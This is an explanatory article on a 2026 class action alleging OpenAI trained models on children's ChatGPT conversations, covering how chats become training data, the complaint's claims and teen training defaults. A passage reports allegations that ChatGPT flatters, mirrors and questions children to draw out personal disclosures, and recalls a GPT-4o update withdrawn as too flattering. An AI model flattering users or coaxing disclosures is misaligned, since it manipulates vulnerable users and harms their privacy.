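# The claim that OpenAI trained its models on minors' sensitive ChatGPT conversations

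## How a ChatGPT conversation can become training data

A mother in Hawaii is suing OpenAI on behalf of her 12-year-old daughter and 16-year-old son. *Hawaii Mother Sues OpenAI Over Children's Data* (Maxwell, 2026) reports her allegation that ChatGPT encouraged both children to share photos and details about their health, emotions and relationships without parental consent. *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs* (Law360) reports the further allegation that OpenAI took sensitive data from millions of young users and trained its models on it.

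A complaint is the document that opens a lawsuit. In it, the plaintiff (the person suing) sets out her allegations before anyone has tested the evidence. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts this complaint among 13 that states and private plaintiffs brought against OpenAI on October 13 and 14, 2026. The complaint is a proposed class action, meaning that a few people sue on behalf of a much larger group, which a judge must still approve as a class.

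The plaintiffs' proposed class would include anyone in the United States who accepted ChatGPT's terms while under 18 and then gave OpenAI "one or more tokens of data", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Federal Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026). ChatGPT runs on language models, programs that process and produce text in small units called tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, as OpenAI explains in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, so a single typed word would meet the data requirement.

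### One message, six uses

Suppose a 12-year-old asks ChatGPT why her skin is breaking out and attaches a selfie, much as the daughter in the lawsuit reportedly did. OpenAI can answer the message, store it, save a detail from it to memory, show it to a human reviewer, pass data from it to another company, or train a model on it. These actions involve different systems and leave different traces, though people often call all of them "using my data".

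To answer the girl, the software converts her words and picture into numbers. The model then calculates which token is likely to come next, adds it, and repeats until the reply is complete. OpenAI says in its *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ* that it resizes images before analysis and that the model does not process a photo's original file name or metadata. The model answers using what it learned earlier, and answering does not change it, so her message would have no effect on the model if OpenAI deleted it at this point.

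OpenAI normally keeps the message, though. A regular chat stays in the user's history until she deletes it. OpenAI says it then removes the chat from its systems within 30 days, unless it has to keep it for security or legal reasons or has already "de-identified and disassociated" it from the account. The *US privacy policy* (2026) links this last exception to users who allow OpenAI to improve its models with their content. OpenAI can therefore still keep a copy of the girl's chat after she deletes it, if it has already removed the copy's link to her account.

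Memory is the ChatGPT feature that carries details about a user into that user's later chats. OpenAI explains in *Memory in ChatGPT* that it stores saved memories separately from the chat history, so deleting the acne conversation doesn't necessarily delete a note that this user worries about her skin. Developers usually build such a feature by giving the model the note as ordinary text along with the user's next question. If ChatGPT brings up her skin a month later, a stored note is a likelier explanation than the model having learned about her in training. However, when a user has the setting "Improve the model for everyone" turned on, OpenAI may use remembered information as well as chats to improve its models.

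OpenAI says its staff or outside service providers may also read the conversation to investigate abuse or a security incident, to help a user or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, and, unless the user has opted out, to improve model performance. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, September 2026) describes reports of this practice on a large scale. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) adds that the contractors review anonymised conversations for model evaluation, and that OpenAI acknowledges some sensitive information may remain visible. Evaluation means scoring the model's answers. If a contractor gives the acne answer two points out of five, OpenAI might later train on that score, or it might only compare it with another model's scores.

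OpenAI shares data with vendors that provide hosting, customer support and payments, and they process it on OpenAI's instructions. It also shares what it calls limited information with marketing partners to promote its own products elsewhere. PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026) dates the first explicit statement of that sharing to the policy of April 30, 2026. OpenAI says that it does not sell users' data or share their ChatGPT conversations with advertisers. The plaintiffs in a lawsuit summarised in the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Data Sharing With Meta and Google* (2026) dispute part of this account, alleging that tracking code in ChatGPT sent users' queries to Meta and Google. If proven, the allegation would establish a disclosure to those companies but would not show how OpenAI trains its models.

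The Hawaii case centres on the use of chats for training, which OpenAI openly acknowledges. *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that ChatGPT improves through "further training" on users' conversations, except those of people who have opted out. The page said the same in March 2026. OpenAI applies the same rules to images as to other content, so both the selfie and the question can be used for training.

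### What training does to a model

A model is largely a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine the probability it gives each possible next token. Training adjusts those numbers using examples. OpenAI illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." Early in training, the model's guesses are close to random. After training on a large number of sentences, it gives a high probability to words such as "right", "around" and "back".

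The arithmetic behind this is standard across the field. Let p be the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The training program computes an error, usually −ln(p), which is large when the model found the right token unlikely. At p = 0.02 the error is about 3.9, and at p = 0.5 it is about 0.7. The program then works out, for every weight, which direction of change would lower the error, and moves the weight a very small step that way:

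new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error)

Training on one sentence typically changes a model's weights very slightly, and the model's abilities come from repeating this adjustment over an enormous number of examples. OpenAI concludes from this that its models keep no copies of their training data, though researchers have found that models can reproduce some passages from it, which they call memorization.

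OpenAI names three sources of training data for its models: publicly available internet content, material from partner companies, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. Developers train models in two broad stages. First, in pre-training, the model learns to predict text by training on very large collections of it. The resulting model can continue almost any text but does not reliably behave like an assistant. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, hold a conversation and decline some requests, using much smaller and more carefully chosen sets of examples, ratings and tasks.

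User conversations fit most naturally into post-training because they show what people ask and where the model's answers disappoint them. The phrase "further training" also suggests post-training. But OpenAI says only that it may use different types of information at different stages, and it does not say which stage uses consumer chats. Whatever the stage, the girl's message would ordinarily affect a later version of the model, since the version that answered her had already finished its training.

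### From a chat to a change in the weights

Using a stored chat to adjust a model takes roughly four steps. OpenAI describes the beginning in some detail but says very little about the later parts.

OpenAI publishes rules on which conversations are eligible for training. By default, it excludes business, enterprise and education workspaces. It also excludes temporary chats and new conversations from people who have turned off model training, which is on by default for personal accounts, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. If a user who has opted out presses thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation.

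A chat that is eligible for training may never be used for it. A company with a popular chatbot collects far more conversations than it needs, most of them repetitive, so developers generally take samples or search for informative cases, such as a question the model handled badly. OpenAI does not state on its help pages what share of eligible chats it trains on or how it selects them.

OpenAI says that it then takes steps to reduce the personal information in the data before training on it, and the choice of "reduce" over "remove" seems deliberate. For training data in general, it mentions using filters, excluding sources that aggregate personal data, and deleting duplicates, which lowers the risk that a model will repeat a passage. It does not explain how it treats chats in particular. Developers commonly run software that looks for names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers,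 and deletes them or replaces them with placeholders.

The acne question contains no name or address, so this kind of filter would remove nothing and the health detail would stay in. In the selfie, the face itself identifies the person. A company could blur the face, drop the picture and keep the text, or leave the image unchanged. OpenAI does not say which it does.

What remains must then be turned into training examples, and a reader has to infer how almost entirely from general practice. The simplest method is to pair the girl's question with a good answer, which might be the original reply or a human trainer's rewrite. Developers often compute the error on the answer alone, so the model practices replying to her question but not producing it, although her words still affect how the model's weights change.

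Another common method uses ratings. A reviewer, or a second model, compares two answers to the same question and marks the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to train a separate scoring model. If the two answers score a and b, the standard formula for the chance that a person would prefer the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(a−b)), so a one-point lead means a chance of about 73%. The chatbot's model then writes many answers, the scoring model scores them, and the training program adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A thumbs down from the girl could serve as one of these ratings, or it could only flag the conversation for somebody to look at.

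A conversation could also influence training indirectly. OpenAI says that it increasingly trains on synthetic data, including prompts that its own models generate. A developer could have a model write a question about acne that resembles the girl's, and train on that instead. Her sentence would then have influenced the training set without appearing in it. OpenAI does not say whether it uses consumer chats this way, and it is not obvious whether a court would count this as training on her data.

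In the last step, training adjusts the model's weights. Deleting the chat afterward does not reverse this, and neither does opting out, which OpenAI says applies only to new conversations.

OpenAI's wording makes this process harder to follow, because it often says that content helps "improve model performance", which can cover more than training. For business customers who choose to share data, OpenAI lists the purposes separately: finding usage patterns, measuring a model's quality, and informing later evaluation and training. If OpenAI uses consumer chats in a similar way, which seems plausible, then some conversations that "improve the model" never enter a training set.

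### Why evidence of one use does not prove another

Each of the six uses needs its own proof, and each asks a parent to agree to something different.

| Use of the message | What would show that it happened | What a parent would be agreeing to |
|---|---|---|
| Answering it | The reply on the screen | The child using the service at all |
| Storing it | The chat in her history or in a data export | OpenAI keeping her words and photo |
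| Saving a detail to memory | A saved memory, or a later reply that draws on the earlier chat | ChatGPT accumulating details about her |
| Showing it to a reviewer | OpenAI's access logs, or a reviewer's testimony | A stranger reading it |
| Passing data to a third party | Network traffic or a vendor's records | Another company holding it |
| Training on it | Records of what went into a training set, or a model that reproduces the text | A lasting effect on a product that other people use |

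OpenAI states that memory and model training have separate settings, and that turning off training does not delete saved chats. A parent who turns off memory may wrongly believe that this also turns off training.

The plaintiffs in the lawsuit reportedly point to ChatGPT's memory, its follow-up questions and its mirroring of a user's style as features that led children to reveal more. If they are right, that helps to explain how OpenAI came to hold the information, but it does not show what OpenAI did with it. OpenAI's statement that it "may" train on conversations is better evidence about training because it comes from the company and describes the practice directly, but it does not establish whether any particular girl's selfie went into a training set. OpenAI holds the records that could settle this, and the plaintiffs would have to seek them through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in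 which each side can demand documents from the other.

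## The October 2026 complaint and what it says about two children

The Hawaii mother filed her complaint on Tuesday, October 13, 2026, in the federal court in San Francisco, as *Doe v. OpenAI Foundation*, No. 3:26-cv-11781. She sues under the name Jane Doe, and her daughter and son appear as MC1 and MC2, presumably for "minor child".

Bot Mutiny, a small outlet that reviewed the complaint and quotes from it, lists four defendants: the OpenAI Foundation (formerly OpenAI, Inc.) and three related companies, OpenAI Group PBC, OpenAI Holdings, LLC and OpenAI OpCo, LLC. The Foundation is a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. By suing all four, the plaintiffs don't have to work out before discovery which of them ran ChatGPT, which held the children's data and which profited from it. Four law firms represent the family: Yetter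 Coleman, Umberg/Zipser, Sheeren Law and EdTech Law Center. Paul Yetter of Yetter Coleman is the lead attorney.

The plaintiffs ask the court to declare that OpenAI's way of obtaining parental consent has no legal effect and that ChatGPT's terms are void for minors. They also want OpenAI to give up what it gained from the data. They propose restitution (returning a benefit to the person it came from), a constructive trust (a court treats the defendant as holding property on someone else's behalf) or disgorgement (the defendant gives up its gains, regardless of what the victim lost). They also seek a stake in OpenAI or the cash equivalent, punitive damages, attorneys' fees and a jury trial.

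The case relies on California's rules about minors' contracts rather than a privacy or consumer statute, according to Blanco's *Demanda contra OpenAI* (2026), which draws on coverage by CNET, Bloomberg Law and the site Open Class Actions. Blanco considers this an unusual legal bet. This choice also affects how much the plaintiffs have to prove about training, since their main objection is that OpenAI took the data at all.

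### Who would be in the class

The proposed class would include anyone who clicked "Continue" on ChatGPT's terms while under 18 and then sent at least one token of data, at any time since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Many of these people are now adults. Someone who was 17 at the release was 20 or 21 when the mother filed the suit.

The definition is broad in other ways too. It depends on the person's age when they accepted the terms, not when they sent data, so it seems to cover someone who accepted at 17 and typed everything at 19. It includes children who entered a false age, and it makes no exception for teenagers whose parents approved of the account.

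Class membership does not depend on whether OpenAI trained on anything the person sent. A teenager who turned off "Improve the model for everyone" on the first day would still belong to the class. The plaintiffs want the court to set each child's award in proportion to the number of tokens the child sent to ChatGPT, whether or not those tokens reached a training set.

Before the case can proceed as a class action, a judge must find that the class members share legal or factual questions and that the two children's claims are typical of the rest. For a class seeking money, the judge usually also has to find that the shared questions outweigh the individual ones. The broad class definition probably helps the plaintiffs here, because a court could decide once for millions of people whether a child's click can stand in for a parent's consent, but might have to decide separately for each child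 whether OpenAI trained on their chats. OpenAI could still argue that the class raises individual questions, such as who lied about their age and whose parents actually agreed.

### What the two children shared

The daughter began using ChatGPT in February 2026 to ask about dinner and homework. Maxwell, relaying the San Francisco Chronicle's report, says her questions became more personal. She uploaded selfies because she was worried about acne, and asked about her cheeks and what a normal weight was for her age.

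She also asked about her moods. In one exchange that Blanco relays from CNET, she asked why everything made her angry now, especially when her mother asked her to do things. ChatGPT offered possible reasons, then thanked her for telling it her age and said that being 12 was important context.

OpenAI's terms bar children under 13 from ChatGPT. The plaintiffs allege that the daughter twice told ChatGPT she was 12 and that it continued the conversation each time. According to the complaint, children opening an account only have to give their names, "say they are at least 13 years old, and click 'Continue.'" If the daughter signed up this way, she presumably gave a false age, and OpenAI may use that in its defense. But her later messages contradicted that age, and OpenAI had those messages on its systems.

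The reply about being 12 is good evidence that the model used her age in composing its answer, but weaker evidence about what the company knew. An age stated in a conversation does not automatically reach the system that holds her registered age, or a member of staff who could close the account. OpenAI could have built software to detect such statements and act on them. Its internal records would be needed to show whether it had, and whether that software missed her or flagged her without effect.

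Her brother, who is 16, started using ChatGPT in January 2026. He used it for schoolwork and relationship advice, and he uploaded photos of himself and his surroundings. Unlike his sister, he is old enough to use ChatGPT with a parent's permission under OpenAI's terms, so the dispute in his case is about whether OpenAI obtained that permission. Yetter said in a statement on the case that OpenAI treats a child's click on the button "as proof that their parent consented to that use".

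Some of what the children shared was also about other people. The daughter's question about her anger described her mother. Questions about a relationship usually describe a boyfriend, girlfriend or friend, who may never have accepted ChatGPT's terms. Photos of a teenager's surroundings may show a home, school or sibling. The proposed class covers only people who typed or uploaded the data, so it leaves out the people they described unless those people were young users themselves.

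This part of the complaint should be relatively easy to check. If the family still has the chats, they can produce them, and OpenAI can compare them with its own copies. The full history would also show how typical the quoted exchanges were. Lawyers choose the most striking messages for a complaint, and most of the 12-year-old's chats over those eight months could have been about everyday subjects such as fractions and pasta.

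### How ChatGPT allegedly drew the children out

The plaintiffs attribute the move from homework to selfies to ChatGPT's design. They allege that OpenAI built the product to draw out health information, details of family and social life, photos and voice recordings. This allegation is broader than the reports about the two children, which mention text and photos but no voice recordings.

The complaint points to several features. ChatGPT writes in the first person, which makes it seem more like a friend than a search engine. It flatters users, imitates their way of writing, and often ends an answer with a question, which invites another message. Its memory can carry a detail from one conversation into another. A child who asks about a pimple might get a kind word, some advice and a question about how long she has had it. If she mentions her diet in reply, ChatGPT could bring it up in a later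 conversation about something else.

These features plausibly lead children to say more, but most of them also have an ordinary explanation. A sensible answer about a normal weight depends on the person's age and height, so a follow-up question may simply be part of a good answer. A model predicts each token from the whole conversation so far, which makes a casual reply to a casual message likely even if nobody planned it. Flattery can arise from training on users' ratings, because people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o for being too flattering and said it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback.

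So the features could have the effect the plaintiffs describe without OpenAI having intended it. Internal documents would be much better evidence of intent. For example, the plaintiffs might look for experiments in which OpenAI compared versions of ChatGPT by how much users disclosed, or for messages in which staff discussed personal conversations as a source of training data. Intent matters most for punitive damages, which in California generally require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud.

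The most prominent evidence so far about OpenAI's attitude is a remark by its chief executive, Sam Altman. The complaint quotes him saying that people talk to ChatGPT about the most personal things in their lives, and that young people especially use it "as a therapist, a life coach" and talk to it about their relationship problems. The plaintiffs cite this to show that OpenAI wants people to share such things.

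Altman said this in July 2025 on a podcast hosted by the comedian Theo Von. His point was that the law protects what a patient tells a therapist but gives no similar protection to a conversation with ChatGPT, which he presented as a problem to fix. The remark is strong evidence that OpenAI's leadership knew young people were confiding in ChatGPT, at least five months before either of these children began using it, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI wanted them to confide. Altman also did not specify whether "young people" meant minors or people in their twenties, and the quoted words are not about training.

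### The training allegation and what it rests on

In the complaint, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI collected "vast amounts of highly sensitive and valuable data" from millions of young users, wording that both Law360 and Bot Mutiny quote. They also allege that OpenAI used the data to train its models and to build a profile of each child. Arntz (2026), in *OpenAI sued over children safety and data use*, and Blanco both describe these allegations, and Blanco adds that the profiles allegedly come from ChatGPT's memory feature.

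The family can look for evidence of a profile by opening the saved memories in each account or asking ChatGPT what information it has about the child, but they have no similar way to inspect a training set. A complaint about training therefore almost has to begin with indirect evidence, so the lack of direct proof at this stage does little to weaken the plaintiffs' claim.

The best indirect evidence is OpenAI's own account of its practices. According to Bot Mutiny, the complaint says OpenAI acknowledges that its terms permit it to use children's data. This is the plaintiffs' description of OpenAI's position, and terms that permit the use don't show that it happened. But OpenAI acknowledges on its help pages that it does train on consumer chats. The plaintiffs still have to connect that practice to minors, and then to these two minors.

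Altman's remark is not evidence for either step. The design features are weak evidence, since a company that trains on conversations has some reason to want revealing ones, but the same features could serve to keep users coming back or to sell subscriptions.

The allegation looks weakest in its evidence about the two accounts themselves. Bot Mutiny reports no training record, no employee's testimony and no case of a model reproducing what either child wrote. Maxwell and Arntz don't mention any either. The specific facts in their reports, such as the selfies, the questions about weight and the two statements of age, all concern what the children sent to ChatGPT.

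None of the three mentions whether "Improve the model for everyone" was on for either account. This gap is significant because the setting is one of the few relevant facts the family can check without OpenAI's help. If it was on, OpenAI's published rules allowed training on the children's ordinary chats. If it was off from the beginning, those rules excluded the chats, apart from any a child rated with a thumbs up or down, and the plaintiffs would have to show that OpenAI broke its own rules. A screenshot taken today would show only the current setting, so OpenAI's logs of past changes would be better evidence.

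The plaintiffs may not have thought the setting important. On their theory, the terms that let OpenAI use the data are void, and a child's failure to turn the setting off would not count as consent. If a court accepts this, the setting would not decide whether OpenAI had permission, but it would still be relevant to whether OpenAI trained on the chats.

### From "may be used" to "was used"

How much OpenAI's general statements help the plaintiffs depends on what they want to prove. A rough calculation can illustrate this, but it requires some invented numbers because OpenAI does not publish the share of eligible conversations it trains on.

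Suppose that the daughter had one conversation a day for eight months, or about 240 in total, that all of them were eligible, and that OpenAI chose conversations at random. If f is the share that it chose, the probability that it trained on at least one of hers is

1 − (1 − f)^240

| Share of eligible chats used (f) | Chance that a particular chat, such as one with a selfie, was used | Chance that at least one of her 240 chats was used |
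|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 21% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 2.4% |

The claim about minors as a group is much easier to support. If a million minors had one eligible conversation each, even the lowest share in the table would put about 100 of those conversations into training. With millions of young users over nearly four years, OpenAI very likely trained on some minors' chats, unless it had an effective way to exclude them. Children who enter a false age are harder to exclude.

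The claim that OpenAI trained on something the daughter wrote is uncertain, but in this example it is more likely than not if OpenAI uses at least about 0.3% of eligible chats. The claim that OpenAI trained on one particular selfie is unlikely at every share in the table, and general statements about OpenAI's practices could not establish it.

OpenAI doesn't select conversations at random, so the real figures could be much higher or lower. If it looks for conversations in which the model handled a sensitive subject badly, a 12-year-old's questions about her weight might be much more likely than average to be chosen. If it removes conversations that mention a young age, the chance might be close to zero. OpenAI also may not have trained any model on a chat from September 2026 by the time the mother sued.

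The plaintiffs will also need more proof as the case goes on. If OpenAI asks the judge to dismiss the case, the judge will assume that the factual allegations are true and decide whether they make the claim plausible. OpenAI's published statements would probably be enough at that stage, at least if the children's settings allowed training. At trial, the plaintiffs would have to show with evidence that their account is more likely true than not. Courts are often reluctant to decide a fact about one person from a general rate alone, and they would expect the plaintiffs to have asked OpenAI for its records.

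Those records may not connect MC1 to a training set if OpenAI removed the link between the daughter's chats and her account before training on them. The plaintiffs could instead ask for a search of the training data for the exact wording of her messages or a copy of her photo. A match would be very strong evidence. A failed search would be harder to interpret, because OpenAI might have altered the text, cropped or dropped the image, or deleted that version of the dataset.

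The plaintiffs might win without settling any of this. Their claim for money is for unjust enrichment, which requires them to show that OpenAI received a benefit it should not keep. Training is the most obvious way a child's messages could have benefited the company, though the plaintiffs might argue that holding the data, or using it to keep a child engaged, was a benefit too. But a demand for part of the company's value is much easier to justify if the data helped build its models, so the training allegation probably matters more to how much the plaintiffs could recover than to whether OpenAI did anything wrong.

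### OpenAI's response and the state of the case

OpenAI disputes the claims. Arntz reports that it called the lawsuit "misguided" and pointed to its protections for younger users, and Blanco reports that it strongly disagrees with the suit. Maxwell quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, but he seems to be responding to the lawsuits that eight states filed the next day.

In its response, as reported, OpenAI neither denied that it trains on minors' conversations nor said whether it had trained on these children's. The main protection mentioned in the coverage is ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI released in August 2026 with parental controls, break reminders and other safeguards. Break reminders don't affect training, though parental controls might if they let a parent turn it off. The product came out about six months after the daughter opened her account, so it could not have protected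 her earlier messages.

OpenAI will have to be more specific if it files an answer, a defendant's formal response to a complaint. Federal rules require it to admit each allegation, deny it, or state that it lacks the knowledge to do either. OpenAI would have difficulty claiming that it does not know whether it trains on minors' chats in general, though it might say it does not know whether it trained on the chats of these two children. It can postpone its answer by first moving to dismiss the case.

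OpenAI could also ask the court to send the dispute to arbitration, a private process that would replace the lawsuit. ChatGPT's terms include an arbitration clause, which the plaintiffs argue is void along with the rest of the terms. An early ruling could therefore be about whether the case belongs in court. If OpenAI won that argument, the public might learn very little about its training data from this case.

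According to Blanco, the case had no assigned judge or certified class on the day it was filed, and other families had nothing to claim. Bot Mutiny found no answer from OpenAI the following day. A defendant in federal court normally has 21 days to respond after the plaintiff formally delivers the complaint, or 60 days from the plaintiff's request if it agrees to skip formal delivery. The 60-day deadline could fall no earlier than Monday, December 14, 2026, because the sixtieth day after filing is a Saturday. Parties often agree to extend the deadline.

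The suit is also procedurally separate from four that private plaintiffs filed in San Francisco's state court on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix report that Tech Justice Law, the organisation behind those cases, expects them to join a coordinated California proceeding that already includes many of its earlier suits against OpenAI. That proceeding is for state-court cases, so its judge will not decide the Hawaii family's claims.

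## OpenAI's training settings and what they default to for teenagers

If nobody changed the settings on the two Hawaii children's accounts, OpenAI's published rules almost certainly allowed it to train on their ordinary chats. According to OpenAI's help pages, "Improve the model for everyone" is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts. The setting syncs across phone and computer when the user is signed in.

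Turning the setting off protects new conversations only. OpenAI says in *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a help page for families, that existing conversations may continue under their previous settings. If a teenager opts out but keeps returning to one long chat about her moods, the messages she adds there might still be eligible for training. Starting a new chat would avoid this.

### Which default a teenager gets

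OpenAI lets a parent link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's and control certain settings, including "Improve the model for everyone," which OpenAI lists as on by default. If the parent links the accounts and does nothing else, training stays on and the teenager can't turn it off while the accounts are linked. OpenAI doesn't explain whether linking keeps or resets the choice of a teenager who had already opted out.

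OpenAI doesn't state a separate default for teenagers with no linked parent, but its general rule for personal accounts has no exception for age. Nor does OpenAI mention one in several places where it would be natural to do so. *Strong Teen Safety Protections* compares what adults and teenagers get, with entries on advertising, health records and search filtering but none on training. OpenAI's US privacy policy of May 2026 rules out targeted advertising for users the company knows to be under 18 but makes no similar promise about training. An unlinked teenager's chats are therefore almost certainly eligible for training by default, and only the teenager can change that from inside the account.

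The launch of ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026 doesn't seem to have changed either default. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) covers homework tools, content safeguards and new notifications for parents, but doesn't mention turning training off. The evidence is firmer for linked accounts, because the help page for families refers to ChatGPT for Teens and still lists training as on. OpenAI could have changed the default for unlinked teenagers without announcing it, but it faces lawsuits over children's data and would have good reason to publicize such a change.

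The parent's control ends when OpenAI identifies the user as 18 or older. According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, the account loses its teen protections but its other settings stay the same. A parent's opt-out should therefore carry over into the adult account, as should a training setting left at its default.

### What happens to a chat in practice

| Situation | May OpenAI train on the chat? | Who can change that |
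|---|---|---|
| Using ChatGPT signed out | Yes, unless someone has turned the setting off in that browser | Anyone using the browser |
| Personal account, setting untouched | Yes | The account holder |
| Teen account with no linked parent, setting untouched | Almost certainly yes | The teenager |
| Linked teen account, setting untouched | Yes | The parent |
| Linked teen account after the parent turns training off | No, for new conversations | The parent, though the teenager can unlink the accounts |
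| Thumbs up or thumbs down after opting out | Yes, the entire conversation | The user, by not rating replies |
| Temporary chat | No, unless the user saves it as a regular chat | The user |
| Voice conversation | It depends partly on a separate voice control | The user; a linked parent can turn voice mode off altogether |
| Account in a school-managed workspace | No, by default | The school |

Even if a parent turns training off, the setting may not cover everything the teenager types. The parent's choice applies to the teenager's account, but OpenAI stores a signed-out user's choice in the browser. A teenager who signs out, or who uses ChatGPT on a friend's laptop without signing in, presumably gets the default setting.

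The teenager can also unlink the accounts at any time. OpenAI then notifies the parent, who loses control of the settings. If the parent had blocked ChatGPT's health feature, unlinking lifts the block. OpenAI doesn't say whether a parent's training opt-out also lapses or stays in place until the teenager changes it.

If a user who has opted out of training rates an answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. OpenAI does not say whether a teenager's rating also overrides a parent's decision to opt out. If it does, a girl who presses thumbs down on a bad answer about her weight would make that conversation eligible for training, even though it may be the one her parent most wanted to keep out.

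OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?* confirms that voice mode has its own training control, but does not give that control's default. A parent who has turned off the main setting should probably check the voice control too.

OpenAI doesn't train on what students type into school-managed ChatGPT Edu accounts unless the school chooses to share data. If a student asks the same question in a personal account, the consumer default applies, which allows training. Schools also take on a duty that OpenAI doesn't impose on itself at consumer sign-up, because its *Business terms* bar organisations from letting minors use its services without a parent's consent and from sending it personal information about children under 13.

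### Permission, sign-up and age prediction

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since January 1, sets the minimum age at 13, or higher where a country requires it. Users under 18 need their "parent or legal guardian's permission to use the Services." OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* also tells minors to ask a parent to read the terms with them, which the version for American users does not.

This clause requires permission only to use ChatGPT. OpenAI doesn't mention training until much later in the terms, where it tells users who object that they can opt out. A mother who tells her son he can use ChatGPT for chemistry has met the condition as written, but she may not know that OpenAI can train on his chats. California law determines whether a teenager's own click can substitute for her consent.

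OpenAI also doesn't describe contacting a parent during sign-up. It collects a date of birth with other account information and presents linking as optional for families. This fits the complaint's description of sign-up.

After sign-up, OpenAI uses a model to estimate whether the user is under 18. It announced the rollout of age prediction on January 20, 2026, in a post that IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's New Age Radar* quotes. The model uses signals such as the general topics of conversation, the times of day when the user is active and how long the account has existed. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* also lists the user's stated age. When the system isn't confident, OpenAI applies the under-18 experience, according to its *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*.

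Adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers can correct the error through Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie or a government ID. OpenAI acknowledges in *Age prediction in ChatGPT* that the system is imperfect.

When OpenAI predicts that a user is under 18, it automatically applies content safeguards and turns off advertising, but it doesn't appear to turn off training on their conversations. On the same help page, OpenAI reminds users that they can control training themselves through the "Improve the model for everyone" setting.

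To link their accounts, either the parent or the teenager sends an invitation by text or email, and the other has to accept it. OpenAI describes no check that the adult is the teenager's parent, so a 15-year-old could in principle link to an older friend. Parents can't use this system if they don't know the teenager's account exists or if the teenager ignores the invitation.

Linking also doesn't let the parent read the teenager's conversations. OpenAI has a good reason for this, since some teenagers need to ask about things they can't safely raise at home. But it means the parent decides about training without knowing whether the chats are about algebra or self-harm.

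### When a 12-year-old says she is 13

OpenAI places anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 in ChatGPT for Teens. A 12-year-old who enters a birth date that makes her 13 therefore gets its safeguards, and her chats are almost certainly eligible for training.

Age prediction is unlikely to detect the lie, because the system OpenAI describes predicts whether a user is under or over 18, and this girl really is under 18. If she had claimed to be 25, a correct prediction would move her from the adult version to ChatGPT for Teens. She would be better protected from violent or sexual content, but the product's terms would still exclude her. Making this prediction more accurate would not help, because OpenAI describes no second test that distinguishes a 12-year-old from a 13-year-old.

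OpenAI says that a user can keep using ChatGPT with teen protections without verifying their age, so she would have no reason to send Persona an ID.

OpenAI's US privacy policy says that the company does not knowingly collect personal data from children under 13. It asks anyone who believes a child has provided such data to email the company, which promises to investigate and, "if appropriate", delete the data. The main remedy OpenAI describes therefore depends on someone, such as a parent, discovering the child's account. By then, OpenAI may have months of chats and may already have trained on some of them.

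This makes the Hawaii daughter's alleged statements that she was 12 more important. OpenAI already estimates users' ages partly from the general topics they talk about. Software that looks for a plain statement such as "I'm 12" seems considerably easier to build than a system that infers age from habits, although it would sometimes misread a joke, a story or an adult writing about a child. If OpenAI has no such software, it would have to explain why it looks for indirect signs that a user is a minor without also checking for direct statements of age.

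### Names, health questions and photos

*Clear privacy choices, with protections built in* says that OpenAI works to remove personal identifiers from training sets "wherever possible", a somewhat stronger promise than OpenAI makes on its more detailed help pages. One of its tools for this is Privacy Filter, which OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* (2025) describes as a system for detecting and masking personal information in training data. OpenAI released a Privacy Filter tool on April 22, 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider, a legal blog, reports that the tool works on text and can detect names, addresses, account numbers and private dates, among other personal data.

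Such a filter could mask a child's name and birth date in a message about her weight, but it would probably leave in the health detail, as with the acne question. Whether removing names is enough depends partly on what models retain from their training data.

Even with this filtering, OpenAI's page about consumer data asks users not to enter sensitive information that they "would not want reviewed or used." A 12-year-old who is embarrassed about her skin is much less likely than an adult to have read that advice, or to think of a question about acne as sensitive information.

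OpenAI treats health content separately only in narrow circumstances, which became narrower during 2026. In January, it introduced ChatGPT Health, a separate space for health questions, and promised in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* not to train its foundation models on conversations there. An early help page, *What is ChatGPT Health?*, extended the promise to files and memories, and said that only people over 18 could connect medical records.

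OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice*, updated on November 19, 2026, still excludes from training the data that ChatGPT receives directly from medical providers, Apple Health and similar sources. But OpenAI may now train on conversations that refer to this data, depending on the user's settings. For example, if a patient's hospital record shows a diagnosis of anorexia, OpenAI may train on a chat in which the patient asks ChatGPT to explain the diagnosis, but not on the record itself.

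Eligible American teenagers can now also connect Apple Health and supported medical records to ChatGPT. The health feature is on by default for them, but they must choose to connect each source. The notice does not exempt teenagers from the rule on conversations. A parent with a linked account can turn the feature off, but this only blocks the connection to health data, and the teenager can still ask health questions in ordinary chats.

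Neither of the Hawaii children reportedly used a special health feature. A question about acne in an ordinary chat falls under the same training rule as any other question. Andrew Crawford, a privacy lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, explains in Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) that the United States has no general privacy law and that its medical privacy law, HIPAA, covers only certain holders of data, such as doctors and insurers. Companies like OpenAI therefore largely set their own rules for health information.

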